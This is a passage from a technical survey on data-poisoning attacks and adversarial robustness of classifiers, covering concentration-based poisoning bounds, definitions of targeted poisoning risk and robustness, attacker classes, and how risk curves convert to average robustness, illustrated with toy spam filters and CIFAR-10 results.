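(2/μ) · √(m · ln(2/(1 − ρ))).

The budget still grows like √m, but the factor 1/μ makes it far larger than before. With 10,000 examples, going from 1% to 99% would take up to 46,036 replacements, so the bound is useless because it exceeds the number of examples. The bound drops below m only when m exceeds about 212,000, and with a million examples it is still 46% of the data.

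The same method finds altered test inputs in polynomial time if their features are independent and changes are measured in Hamming distance. But in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that an attacker's limited computing power does protect a classifier from altered inputs in some other learning tasks.

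Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, removed the factor 1/μ. The older attack fails when the initial failure probability is small because it ignores changes smaller than τ. If the probability is already below τ, a single honest example can reduce it to 0 without triggering a replacement, and later replacements cannot raise it again. The new attack measures changes as ratios. It replaces an example if a replacement could multiply the failure probability by at least e^λ, or if the actual example would divide it by at least e^λ. An example that would reduce the probability to 0 always meets the second condition, so the learner always fails if the attacker knows the probabilities exactly.

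To count the replacements, Etesami and colleagues follow the logarithm of the failure probability, which rises from ln δ to 0. Each replacement adds at least λ compared with keeping the example, and the honest draws lower the logarithm by at most λ²/2 each on average. The expected number of replacements, K, therefore satisfies

λK − mλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/δ).

The best choice of λ gives K ≤ √(2m · ln(1/δ)). With m = 10,000 examples and an initial failure probability δ of 1%, this bound is about 304, twice the average budget in the existence theorem. The bound for a fixed budget is also twice the existence theorem's, at about 607. No attack can improve on these bounds in general by more than a constant factor. The result also extends to cases where replacing some examples counts more toward the budget than replacing others.

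The table compares guarantees for raising a 1% failure probability to 99% with 10,000 training examples. The last figure assumes exact probabilities.

| Attack | Needs later examples | Polynomial time | Replacements that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-tampering | No | Yes | 9,999 on average |
| Nearest failing set | Yes | No | 304 |
| Threshold on the difference | No | Yes | No useful bound |
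| Threshold on the ratio | No | Yes | 607 |

A real attacker has to estimate the probabilities, and estimating very small ones takes too many samples. The practical version of the ratio attack therefore stops if the failure probability falls below a threshold. Etesami and colleagues prove that this is unlikely. The attack's running time is polynomial in m, 1/δ and 1/γ, where γ is the chance that the attack doesn't succeed.

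A polynomial-time attack can still be very slow. In the example with 10,000 training examples, the best λ is about 0.03, so the attacker looks for replacements that raise a failure probability of 1% to 1.03%. Estimating a probability of 1% with a standard error of 0.03 percentage points takes about 100,000 training runs, and the attacker has to repeat this for many possible replacements at each position. That may be feasible for a small spam filter, but not for a large neural network.

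Etesami and colleagues prove that, for some failure sets, any method that searches only among training sets close to the original needs exponentially many tries. Their own attack starts by testing random completions that can differ from the original training set in almost every position, even though the attacker ends up replacing only a small share of the examples.

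## What changes in the definitions when the attacker edits the training set?

In the concentration results, the training set is random, and an attack's success is a probability over the draw of that set. But the owner of a trained classifier has one particular training set and many future test inputs. Gao and colleagues therefore hold the training set fixed, let the attacker edit it differently for each test example, and average over the test examples.

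### Loss, risk and robustness under poisoning

Let S be a training set and e = (x, y) a test example with its true label. The learner L may use random numbers, so let σ be its random seed. Once σ is fixed, L_σ returns exactly one hypothesis for each training set. The targeted poisoning loss is the worst loss on e that the attacker can cause:

ℓ_b(S, σ, e) = sup ℓ(L_σ(S′), e), over all S′ that the attacker can make from S with budget b.

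Here sup (supremum) means the least upper bound. Targeted poisoning risk is the average of this loss over the distribution D of test examples:

Risk_b(S, σ) = E[ℓ_b(S, σ, e)], with e drawn from D.

The robustness of e is the smallest budget at which the loss reaches a threshold τ:

Rob^τ(S, σ, e) = inf{b : ℓ_b(S, σ, e) ≥ τ}.

If no budget is large enough, the robustness is infinite. Average robustness is again the mean over D.

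Find-S learned the toy spam filter from two spam emails and three legitimate ones. Suppose the attacker may replace any of these examples with anything. The four emails that begin with 110 have a robustness of 0, because the filter already misses them. Another 27 have a robustness of 1. As in the earlier attacks, a mislabeled empty string makes the filter block all 24 kinds of legitimate mail, and replacing one spam example with a copy of the other lets through 11100 and one of its neighbors. The remaining email, 11111, has infinite robustness because it has every feature, so every filter that Find-S can return will block it.

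The targeted poisoning risk is therefore 12.5% at budget 0 and 96.9% (31/32) at every budget of 1 or more. The average robustness is infinite because one email is never misclassified, whatever the budget. Gao and colleagues point out that this should not happen in natural settings if the attacker can flip every label and the hypothesis class contains the opposite of each of its functions. The class of monotone conjunctions contains none of these opposites.

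### The loss threshold

The threshold τ matters when a prediction can be more or less wrong. Suppose a filter estimates the probability that an email is spam as the share of identical training emails labeled "spam". The training set has ten copies of 11100, all labeled "spam". If the attacker flips b of these labels, the estimate for 11100 becomes 1 − b/10.

With squared error, the loss is (b/10)², and a threshold of 0.5 gives a robustness of 8. With cross-entropy, the loss is −ln(1 − b/10), and the same threshold gives a robustness of 4. The meaning of τ therefore depends on the loss. A sensible choice here is the loss at a reported probability of one half, where the filter no longer rates the correct label as more likely. That is 0.25 for squared error and 0.69 for cross-entropy, and both give a robustness of 5.

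The 0-1 loss takes only the values 0 and 1, so every threshold τ in (0, 1] gives the same robustness. Gao and colleagues set τ = 1 and drop it from the notation. The attack then succeeds if the retrained classifier gives x any label other than y.

### What counts as one edit

For altered inputs, the budget is a distance. For altered training sets it is a number of edits, and Gao and colleagues define five classes of attacker by the edits they allow:

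- Replace: exchange up to b examples for arbitrary ones.
- Flip: change the labels of up to b examples.
- Add: insert up to b examples.
- Remove: delete up to b examples.
- Add or remove: delete up to b examples and insert up to b others.

The same budget can have very different effects in different classes. The table gives the robustness of two emails against each attacker and the risk over all 32 emails at budget 1, using Find-S and the five training examples above. The filter initially classifies both emails correctly.

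| Attacker | Robustness of 11100 (spam) | Robustness of 00010 (legitimate) | Risk at budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 1 | 1 | 96.9% |
| Flip | 1 | 2 | 84.4% |
| Add | ∞ | 1 | 87.5% |
| Remove | 1 | ∞ | 21.9% |
| Add or remove | 1 | 1 | 96.9% |

Adding examples can only make Find-S drop requirements, so it never helps to get spam through. Removing examples can only make Find-S keep more requirements, so it never gets legitimate mail blocked. No number of additions can therefore substitute for removals, or the reverse. A label flip is one kind of replacement, and a replacement is a removal followed by an addition. In general, then, an attacker who can add or remove examples needs no more budget than one who can replace them, who in turn needs no more than one who can flip labels.

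What counts as one edit depends on the definition. Gao and colleagues' last attacker may make b removals and b additions, so replacing an example uses one unit of budget. If removals and additions share a single allowance, it uses two. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives insertions, deletions and modifications separate budgets. It studies bagging, in which many classifiers train on different parts of the data and vote. In the simplest version of its method, a hash of each example's content assigns the example to one part. An insertion or deletion then affects one classifier, but a modification can affect two, because the example may leave one part and join another.

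A count of edits also lacks some properties of a distance. It isn't symmetric when the attacker can only add examples, because an attacker who turns S into S′ by adding an example can't turn S′ back into S by adding more. The count also ignores the size of each change, so altering one pixel of a training photograph counts as much as replacing the whole photograph. Some researchers therefore limit the size of each change as well. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, usually let their attackers alter 1% of the training images (500 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10), but each alteration must be too small for a person to notice.

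Gao and colleagues let the attacker reorder the examples without using any of the budget. Find-S ignores the order, but many neural networks train on examples in sequence, so the order may affect what they learn. If it does, an attacker with a budget of 0 can sometimes cause an error just by reordering the examples, so the risk at budget 0 can exceed the ordinary risk. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, avoid this by comparing the original and edited training sets position by position, so that swapping two different examples counts as two edits.

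When the attacker alters inputs, the infimum distance to an error can equal the budget even though no error lies within that budget. Whole-number budgets remove this difficulty under poisoning, because a finite robustness is always a budget the attacker can actually have. With a graded loss, though, the attacker may get only arbitrarily close to τ without reaching it, and the definition counts that as a success because it uses a supremum.

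### A property of the learner

Risk and robustness describe a hypothesis at test time but a learner under poisoning, because the attacker's edits to the training set have no effect until the learner trains again and returns a new hypothesis.

Two learners can return the same hypothesis but differ in their robustness to poisoning. Consider a learner that ignores its data and always returns the rule "unknown sender, money and link". Find-S returns the same rule when trained on the five emails, so the two filters have the same error region and the same robustness to altered inputs. But editing the training set can't change the first learner's rule, which always blocks 11100, whereas replacing one training email can make Find-S let 11100 through. The fixed rule is useless, however, if the true rule is different.

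The attacker may not know the learner, however. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can flip labels and knows which hypotheses the learner may return, but not how it chooses among them. They define robustness as the smallest number of flips after which some hypothesis in the class fits every training label and gives the test input the label the attacker wants. They note that some authors instead report the largest number of flips that cannot succeed, which is one less. Using their program, they found that flipping two labels out of thousands was enough for a linear classifier to classify one handwritten 0 as a 4.

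This number depends only on the data and the hypothesis class, so an attacker may need more or fewer flips against a real learner. The attacker may need more because several hypotheses can fit the edited labels, and the learner may choose one that still gives the right answer. The attacker may need fewer because many learners tolerate some training errors. Suppose every hypothesis in the class gives the test email the same label as ten training emails, all of them spam. Gupta and colleagues' definition requires ten flips, since the hypothesis must fit all the labels. A learner that minimizes its training errors will change its answer after six, if the change adds no errors on other examples.

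### Does the attacker know the random seed?

Most neural networks start training from random weights, so the same data can produce different classifiers. In the definitions above, the attacker chooses S′ after the seed σ is fixed and can exploit it. Gao and colleagues also define a weak attacker, who must choose S′ before the learner draws a fresh seed:

weak ℓ_b(S, e) = sup E_σ[ℓ(L_σ(S′), e)], over the same training sets S′.

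An attacker who knows the learner's random seed can cause much more loss than a weak attacker, who doesn't know it. Suppose a learner picks one of its 100 training emails at random and gives that email's label to every input. All 100 are labeled spam, and the test email is also spam. An attacker who knows the seed flips the label of the email that the learner will pick, and the loss is 1. A weak attacker who can also flip only one label has to guess which email that is, and the expected loss is 0.01.

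Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, proved that a learner can always avoid this gap. For any learner with some guarantee against attackers who don't see the seed, they constructed another with the same guarantee against attackers who do. In the example, the new learner draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and answers "spam" if u is at most the share of spam in the training set. For any training set, it answers "spam" as often as the old learner. One flip lowers the share from 1 to 0.99, so knowing u helps the attacker only when u is above 0.99, and the average loss is again 0.01.

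The general construction replaces the share of spam with the probability that the original learner would answer 1. It makes the answers on different training sets depend on the seed in the same way, so knowing the seed doesn't help the attacker find a particular weakness. A high risk against attackers who know the seed can therefore result from how a learner uses its randomness, and using the same randomness differently may remove it. The new learner may be improper even if the original was proper.

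Averaging over seeds turns the 0-1 loss into a probability, so the choice of τ matters again. Xu and colleagues tried to make a network give each of 100 CIFAR-10 airplane images each of the nine wrong labels, and ran every attack with eight random initializations. The average success rate was 78.94%. The attack worked all eight times in 58.67% of the 900 cases, and less than 40% of the time in 17.44%. So 58.67% of the cases count as vulnerable if τ is 1, and 82.56% do if τ is 0.4. Causing a particular wrong label is harder than causing any error, so the images are at least as vulnerable under Gao and colleagues' definition.

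### A standard for agnostic learning

An agnostic learner needs a standard to meet. For altered inputs, the natural one is the lowest adversarial risk of any hypothesis in the class. Under poisoning, a hypothesis has no adversarial risk of its own, so Gao and colleagues compare the learner with the lowest ordinary risk in the class H:

Risk_b(S, σ) ≤ ε + inf{Risk(h) : h in H}.

The learner must do almost as well under attack as the best hypothesis does with no attack. Chornomaz and colleagues also measure excess error relative to the best hypothesis with no attack.

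Gao and colleagues also considered comparing the learner's poisoning risk with the lowest that any learner could achieve on the same distribution and training set. They call this "arguably unnatural" because the comparison learner may depend on the distribution, while the real one has to work for every distribution. The comparison learner can ignore the data and return the best hypothesis in H, so its poisoning risk is that hypothesis's ordinary risk. No other proper learner can do better, since the attacker can leave the training set unchanged. The two standards are therefore equal for proper learners.

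### From three success conditions to two

A poisoning attacker leaves x as it is and changes the hypothesis from h = L(S) to h′ = L(S′), which alters all three test-time conditions.

| Condition | Altered input x′ | Altered training set S′ |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | h′(x) ≠ h(x) |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | h′(x) ≠ c(x) |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | h′(x) ≠ c(x) |

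The last two conditions are now identical, because x has only one true label. The label in the test set is the right one to compare with, so evaluators no longer need labels for altered inputs.

The prediction-change and error conditions still differ when the attacker edits the training set. The toy filter wrongly lets 11000 through, so this email has a robustness of 0 under the error condition. Under the prediction-change condition, the attacker has to make the filter block the email. Replacing one training example with 11000 labeled "spam" does this, and it counts as a successful attack even though it corrects the filter's mistake.

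Hanneke and colleagues use the prediction-change condition to separate two sources of risk. They call a learner prediction stable if an attacker can rarely change its prediction on a random test input. Let λ be the probability that the attacker can do so, and let ε be the ordinary error. Then

max(ε, λ) ≤ adversarial risk ≤ ε + λ.

The upper limit holds because an input the attacker can get misclassified was either misclassified already or has a prediction the attacker can change. The lower limit holds because two different predictions for the same input can't both be right. If the attacker can change a prediction, at least one of the original and changed predictions is wrong, and the attacker can obtain either. If a learner is wrong on 3% of inputs and an attacker can change its prediction on 10%, the adversarial risk is between 10% and 13%.

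The lower limit fails when the attacker alters the test input, because the true label can change too, and a perfect spam filter can then change its answer and be right both times. Under poisoning, the test input and its label stay the same, so if the prediction changes, at least one of the two predictions is wrong. Prediction change is therefore a much better substitute for error under poisoning than at test time. Measuring it also requires no true labels, which is why certificates usually guarantee that the prediction will not change, whether or not it is correct. Hanneke and colleagues note that stability alone is not enough, since a learner that always answers 0 is perfectly stable.

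Learning a perfect hypothesis from the original training set no longer guarantees safety. If the only spam examples are 11000 and 11111, Find-S learns the true rule, and no altered input can cause an error. But if an attacker replaces 11000 with a second copy of 11111, Find-S learns a rule that requires all five features and misses seven of the eight kinds of spam.

Suggala and colleagues' stricter condition, which counts only new mistakes, also becomes simpler. Inputs that the classifier already gets wrong count toward the poisoning risk at every budget, so the share of inputs that the attacker can turn from correct to wrong is the poisoning risk minus the ordinary risk. In the toy example with one replacement, this share is 27 of the 32 emails.

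### True and false labels in the training set

The doubt about true labels now concerns the training examples that the attacker edits, whose labels may or may not be correct. Gao and colleagues allow their replacing attacker to use any labels. Many other researchers study clean-label attacks, but use the term in two ways.

Hanneke and colleagues call an example (x, y) clean-label if y is the correct label of x, however unusual x may be. Mahloujifar and colleagues' plausible attacks meet this condition. In Xu and colleagues' attacks, the attacker alters a training image slightly and keeps its original label. That label is still correct only if the alteration hasn't changed what the image shows. The corrupted-instance condition depends on the same assumption about test images. The assumption is reasonable for changes that people can't see, but it fails for emails. If an attacker changes 11100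 to 10100 and keeps the label "spam", the label is false because the new email doesn't mention money.

Requiring correct labels can protect some inputs completely. All real spam has an unknown sender and mentions money, so with correct labels Find-S never drops those two requirements. Its filter therefore never blocks legitimate mail, whatever the attacker's budget. The risk from one replacement falls from 96.9% to 21.9%, and all remaining errors are missed spam.

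How much the requirement helps depends on the learner and on what other edits the attacker may make. Hanneke and colleagues describe work by Avrim Blum and others in which the attacker can add any number of correctly labeled examples. These additions don't harm Find-S, because each added spam email can only remove a condition that isn't in the true rule. But a learner that always predicts the most common label would miss all spam if the attacker added enough legitimate email.

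Attackers who flip labels are at the opposite extreme, since flipping a correct label makes it false. Gupta and colleagues argue that this attack is often more practical, because features can be hard to tamper with, while labels from outside sources commonly contain errors anyway.

### One poisoned training set or many

Targeted poisoning risk lets the attacker see the test example before editing the data. A non-targeted attacker has to choose one poisoned training set for all of them. In symbols, the order of the average and the supremum changes:

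Targeted: E_e[sup over S′ of ℓ(L_σ(S′), e)]

Non-targeted: sup over S′ of E_e[ℓ(L_σ(S′), e)]

Targeted risk is never smaller than non-targeted risk. Suppose there are four equally likely test emails, and the training set contains each of them once with its true label. The learner memorizes these labels and uses them as its predictions, so flipping one label makes the prediction wrong for that email only. At budget 1, the targeted risk is 1 because the attacker can see which email is being tested before flipping its label. The non-targeted risk is 1/4 because the attacker must choose a label to flip without knowing which email will be tested. With a thousand emails, the targeted risk would still be 1, but the non-targeted risk would fall to 1/1000.

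The gap depends on what the attacker knows. Hanneke and colleagues mention subpopulation attacks, in which the attacker knows only that the test example will come from a particular group of inputs. If the attacker learns which two of the four emails include the test example, one flip gives a risk of 1/2.

An attacker who edits the training set may do better by choosing the edits after seeing the test example, because edits that work for one example may be useless for another, and a classifier trains on only one version of the data. In a test-time attack, this timing makes no difference. Changing one email has no effect on any other, so the attacker could decide in advance how to alter every possible input and do just as well.

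Gao and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, an attacker who can flip any fixed share of the labels, however small, can push the targeted risk of any PAC learner close to 1 on some distribution, once the training set is large enough. The bounds for nasty noise imply that non-targeted attacks with small budgets are much less dangerous.

Chen and colleagues call the two kinds of attack sample-wise and global, and argue that poisoning is naturally global because one training set affects every prediction. They observe that many evaluations count the predictions that are individually safe and treat that total as the number that would survive an attack on all of them together. The total is often far too low. In the four-email example, no prediction is individually safe from one flip, but three of the four always survive.

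Their objection is sound if the question is how many mistakes a poisoned classifier will make. It is weaker when the attacker wants only one outcome, like the loan applicant whom both Hanneke and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues describe, who poisons a bank's data to get one application approved. That attack works even if all the bank's other decisions are correct. A targeted risk of 100% means that every applicant could do this alone, but it does not measure what would happen if they all tried at once.

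### Averaging over test inputs or over training sets

Gao and colleagues' risk fixes the training set and averages over test examples. Chosen-instance error fixes the test input and averages over random training sets. Hanneke and colleagues average over both training sets and test examples.

Suppose there are two equally likely training sets and two equally likely test inputs, and an attacker can succeed in exactly two of the four combinations. If the attacker can defeat both inputs after the first training set and neither after the second, the risk is 100% for the first training set and 0% for the second, while each input has an error of 50%. If the attacker can always defeat the first input and never the second, the risk is 50% for both training sets, while the inputs have errors of 100% and 0%. The average over training sets and inputs is 50% in both cases, but the classifier's owner should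 worry about having drawn a bad training set in the first case and about one vulnerable input in the second.

A low double average gives some assurance about a single training set. If it is 1%, at most a tenth of training sets can have a targeted poisoning risk of 10% or more, since otherwise the average would exceed 1%. Gao and colleagues build this assurance into their definition of learnability, which requires low risk for all but a share δ of training sets.

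The difference also limits what we can conclude from the concentration results about a whole population of inputs. Suppose a learner's overall error is 1%. If it gets every input wrong in 1% of training runs, the theorem applies to all inputs, and 304 replacements among 10,000 examples can raise the double average to 99%. If it always gets the same 1% of inputs wrong and the others right, the theorem gives no information about the other 99%. Hanneke and colleagues make this criticism of the earlier work, which showed how to amplify the error on particular inputs but did not measure what share of inputs is vulnerable.

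Real classifiers appear to be somewhere between these cases. Xu and colleagues trained a network on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data from 100 random initializations and recorded how often it classified each test image correctly over the 40 passes through the data. Later attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 airplanes it had classified most consistently and 93.83% of the time on the 50 it had classified least consistently. This fits the theory, in which an attacker makes rare failures common, although the experiment varied the seed and not the training set. But these groups were the extremes, and among 200 randomly chosen airplanes, the correlation between consistency and the success of the same attack was only −0.14. On a dataset with 200 classes, there was no consistent relationship.

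## How are risk at a fixed budget and average robustness converted into each other?

Suppose a test set has four equally likely points with robustness 0, 1, 1 and 3. These numbers could be distances to the nearest error at test time, or numbers of edits to a training set. Risk at budget b is the share of these numbers that are at most b, and average robustness is their mean, 1.25. For the 0-1 loss, risk as a function of the budget is therefore the cumulative distribution function of the robustness of a random test point, and all the conversions follow from this.

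### Average robustness as an area

If an attacker's budget rises steadily from 0, the attack on a point x fails until the budget reaches r(x). The failing budgets therefore cover a stretch of length r(x). Averaging that length over all points gives

Rob(h) = ∫₀^∞ Pr[r(x) > z] dz = ∫₀^∞ (1 − Risk_z(h)) dz.

This is the area between the risk curve and the line at 100%.

| Budget | Risk | Share still safe | Area |
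|---|---|---|---|
| 0 up to 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 up to 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 up to 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 or more | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1.25 |

Mahloujifar and colleagues give this formula for test-time attacks in general. Diochnos and colleagues had already proved it for bit strings, where the Hamming distance is a whole number, so the integral becomes a sum.

With 10,000 random bits and 1% error, a budget of about 117 flips guarantees 50% risk, and the largest possible average robustness is also about 117 flips. In the safest case, the errors are the strings with at most about 4,883 ones, so a string's robustness is its number of ones minus 4,883, or 0 if that is negative. The budget for 50% risk is the median of this quantity, and the average robustness is its mean. The two are almost equal because the distribution is nearly normal.

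### Stopping at a target error

Target-error robustness, the least average change that raises the error to ρ, is also an area. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that if the risk is exactly ρ at some budget ℓ, then

Rob_ρ(h) = ρ · ℓ − ∫₀^ℓ Risk_z(h) dz.

This is the area between the risk curve and a line at height ρ. In the example, the risk is 0.25 at every budget below 1 and reaches 0.75 at budget 1, so the formula gives 0.75 · 1 − 0.25 = 0.5. Counting directly gives the same result, since the attacker moves two points by 1 each and leaves the point at distance 3 alone, which averages to 0.5 over the four points.

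Mahloujifar and colleagues use integration by parts, but a shorter argument also works. The attacker must choose a set S containing at least a share ρ of the distribution. Only a share Risk_z lies within z of an error, so the points in S farther than z from an error make up at least ρ − Risk_z of the distribution. Integrating this bound over z from 0 to ℓ shows that the average change is at least the area in the formula. The attacker achieves exactly this minimum by choosing every point within ℓ of an error.

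The formula applies only if the risk equals ρ at some budget. Here the risk jumps from 0.25 to 0.75, so no budget gives a risk of 0.6. An attacker with that target has to defeat three points, which takes an average budget of 0.5, but the formula would give 0.35 with ρ = 0.6 and ℓ = 1.

The target-error values together contain as much information as the risk curve. In the example they are 0, 0.5 and 1.25 at error levels of 0.25, 0.75 and 1. Raising the error from 0.25 to 0.75 adds 0.5 to the value, so the points involved are at distance 0.5/0.5 = 1. Raising it from 0.75 to 1 adds another 0.75, so the last point is at distance 0.75/0.25 = 3. Average robustness alone does not determine the curve. Four points at distances 1, 1, 1 and 2 also average 1.25, but their risk at budget 0 is zero instead of 25%.

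### Counting edits to a training set

Gao and colleagues prove the same relation for poisoning. With the training set S and the seed σ fixed, the robustness of each test example is a whole number of edits (or infinite), so the risk can change only at whole-number budgets and a sum replaces the integral:

Rob(S, σ) = Σ (1 − Risk_i(S, σ)), over i = 0, 1, 2, …

If the risk reaches 100% at some budget b, this equals b − (Risk₀ + Risk₁ + … + Risk_(b−1)).

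Now suppose the four numbers count edits. The learner already gets one test example wrong, two others need one edit each, and the last needs three. The risk is 0.25 with no edits and 0.75 with a budget of one or two, so the average robustness is 3 − (0.25 + 0.75 + 0.75) = 1.25 edits.

Gao and colleagues do not state the target-error formula for poisoning, but it also holds there because its proof uses only the distribution of robustness. For ρ = 0.75 it again gives 0.5. Under poisoning, this is an average over separate attacks, each starting from the original training set, whereas at test time one attacker could make all the changes to a stream of inputs.

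A sum over whole-number budgets can be too high when distances are not whole numbers. If one of the two points at distance 1 were at 0.5 instead, the average would fall to 1.125, but the risks at budgets 0, 1, 2 and 3, and therefore the sum, would stay the same. For evenly spaced budgets, the overestimate is at most the gap between consecutive budgets.

### Losses with more than two values

When a prediction can be more or less wrong, Gao and colleagues recover the risk from robustness by integrating over the loss threshold τ:

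Risk_b(S, σ) = ∫₀^∞ Pr[Rob^τ(S, σ, e) ≤ b] dτ, with e drawn from D.

The same reasoning applies with loss in place of distance. The worst loss on an example within budget b equals the length of the range of thresholds that this loss reaches. The worst loss reaches a threshold τ exactly when the example's robustness at τ is at most b.

The earlier spam filter estimates the probability of spam as the share of identical training emails labeled "spam". Suppose one test email has 10 copies in the training set and another has 20, all labeled "spam", and an attacker can flip five labels. The worst squared errors are (5/10)² = 0.25 and (5/20)² = 0.0625, which average 0.15625. Five flips can raise the squared error to at least τ for both emails when τ is at most 0.0625, for only the first when τ is between 0.0625 and 0.25, and for neither when τ is above 0.25. Integrating the share of emails for which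 five flips are enough over τ gives the same average, 1 · 0.0625 + 0.5 · 0.1875 = 0.15625.

With the 0-1 loss, the probability inside the integral is the same for every τ up to 1 and is zero above 1. The integral therefore equals the share of examples with robustness at most b.

Gao and colleagues state the reverse conversion only for the 0-1 loss, and a small example shows why. Suppose two learners have no loss at budget 0 and a loss of 1 on every test example at budget 2. At budget 1, learner A has a loss of 0.5 on every example, while learner B has a loss of 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Both have risks of 0, 0.5 and 1, but their average robustness differs:

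| Threshold | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| τ = 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

The risk curve therefore cannot even determine which learner is more robust. An average loss of 0.5 can come from many moderate losses or a few large ones, and the number of losses that reach the threshold τ can differ between the two cases. The remedy is to fix τ and record, at each budget, the share of examples whose worst loss is at least τ. This turns the graded loss into a 0-1 loss, so the sum formula gives the average robustness for that τ, though each threshold needs its own curve.

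### One budget is not enough

Benchmarks usually report risk at one budget, which only loosely bounds average robustness. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench classifies 75.28% of images correctly under ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. Even if that figure is exact, the nearest error to each of those images could be barely more than 8/255 away or as far away as 1, the largest possible change to a pixel value. The average robustness could therefore be anywhere from about 0.024 to 0.76.

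Comparing models at a single budget can also be misleading, because their ranking may change at other budgets. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting robustness as a function of the budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, then proved that for any two disjoint sets of budgets, there are a distribution and two classifiers such that one classifier has lower risk at every budget in the first set and the other has lower risk at every budget in the second.

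They found similar reversals among published CIFAR-10 models. The table shows the measured risk of two of them under ℓ∞ attacks.

| Budget | Adversarial training | Training with a robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38% | 43% |
| 4/255 | 68% | 57% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% |

Three budgets are still too few to rank these models by average robustness. Risk never falls as the budget grows, so each measured risk is a lower bound on the risk at larger budgets and an upper bound on the risk at smaller ones. If every distance above 8/255 is counted as 8/255, the average lies between 1.9/255 and 4.1/255 for adversarial training and between 2.9/255 and 4.4/255 for the robust loss. These ranges overlap, so either model could have the higher average.

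Getting the whole curve need not take much more work, since a minimum-norm attack gives it in one run. For a fixed-budget attack, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) suggests using binary search to find the smallest successful budget for each input. Scionis and colleagues needed a curve for AutoAttack, which does not output distances, so they ran it at ten budgets for each model and joined the results with straight lines.

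### Infinite averages

Suppose no attack can succeed on the last of the four points. Once the risk reaches 75%, it stays there however large the budget is. Every further unit of budget then adds 0.25 to the area, so the average robustness is infinite. The risks at budgets 0, 1 and 2 and the target-error robustness of 0.5 at ρ = 0.75 do not change.

At test time, under the error-region condition, a single error anywhere gives every input a finite robustness, as long as the distance between any two inputs is finite. Robustness is therefore infinite only if the learned rule makes no errors. Diochnos and colleagues' graphs of average robustness leave out the rules that Find-S learned perfectly, for which average robustness is infinite.

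Average robustness can also be infinite when every input is vulnerable at some finite budget. For example, if the share of inputs still safe at budget z is 1/(1 + z), the area under that curve, which equals the average, is infinite. Mahloujifar and colleagues warn that this integral may not converge. Divergence requires unbounded distances, so it cannot happen with images whose pixel values have a fixed range.

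Under poisoning, a single test example with no successful edits makes average robustness infinite, because each example has its own set of successful edits. In the toy spam filter, the email 11111 alone makes the average infinite, although four of the other emails need no replacement and 27 need only one.

One solution is to cap each robustness at a largest budget B, which is the same as stopping the sum after B terms. The toy training set has five examples, so five is a natural cap, and it gives an average of (27 · 1 + 1 · 5)/32 = 1 replacement. With a cap of 100, the average would be almost 4, though the filter is no safer. A capped average therefore means little unless the cap is reported with it. Another option is the median, which is 1 here whatever the cap and stays finite whenever attacks can succeed on more than half of the examples.

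Very large values cause similar trouble in practice. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. It uses the votes to calculate a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer. Researchers often rank these classifiers by their average certified radius. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proves that a trivial classifier can make this average arbitrarily large and that gains on easy inputs have an extreme effect on it. Existing training methods raised the average while making models less robust on hard inputs. The researchers matched or beat the best published averages on CIFAR-10 by discarding hard inputs and concentrating on easy ones. They recommend abandoning the metric, and the experiment is a strong argument against using it alone to rank models.

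### Bounds change direction

Average robustness is the area above the risk curve, so a lower bound on risk gives an upper bound on robustness. Attacks and concentration theorems both give lower bounds on risk, so neither can show that a classifier is robust.

Mahloujifar and colleagues state the conversion for a target error. If L_z is a lower bound on the risk at each budget z, and L_ℓ is at least ρ, then

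Rob_ρ(h) ≤ ℓ − ∫₀^ℓ L_z dz.

Suppose an attack on the four points finds changes of size 0, 1, 2 and 3, but misses a smaller change for the third point. Its risk estimates at budgets 0 to 3 are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. For ρ = 1, the bound is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, compared with a true average of 1.25. For ρ = 0.75, it is 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, far above the true value of 0.5. The bound is loose here because it uses ℓ where the exact formula uses ρ · ℓ. When the estimates come from an attack, averaging the changes it finds gives a better bound, here (0 + 1 + 2)/4 = 0.75.

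A defender needs upper bounds on risk to prove a lower bound on average robustness. For example, if at least 75% of the points are provably safe at every budget below 1, the average robustness is at least 0.75, regardless of the risk at larger budgets.

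## How many edits to the training set can a learner withstand?

To show that a learner is safe, a defender needs an upper bound on its targeted poisoning risk that holds against every attack. Learning theory can provide one for a whole hypothesis class. Gao and colleagues extend PAC learning for this purpose and let the attacker's budget b depend on the number of training examples m. A class H is learnable under targeted poisoning with budget b(m) if some learner, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, satisfies

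Pr[Risk_b(S, σ) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

for large enough m and every distribution on which some hypothesis in H makes no errors. The probability is over the training set S and the learner's random seed σ. With a budget of 0, this is ordinary PAC learning in the realizable case.

Learnability under poisoning depends on the share of the training set that the attacker can edit. If the number of edits b grows more slowly than the training set size m, for example as √m, this share shrinks to zero and every PAC-learnable class stays learnable. If the share stays constant, however small, some simple classes are no longer learnable.

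### Training on a small random sample

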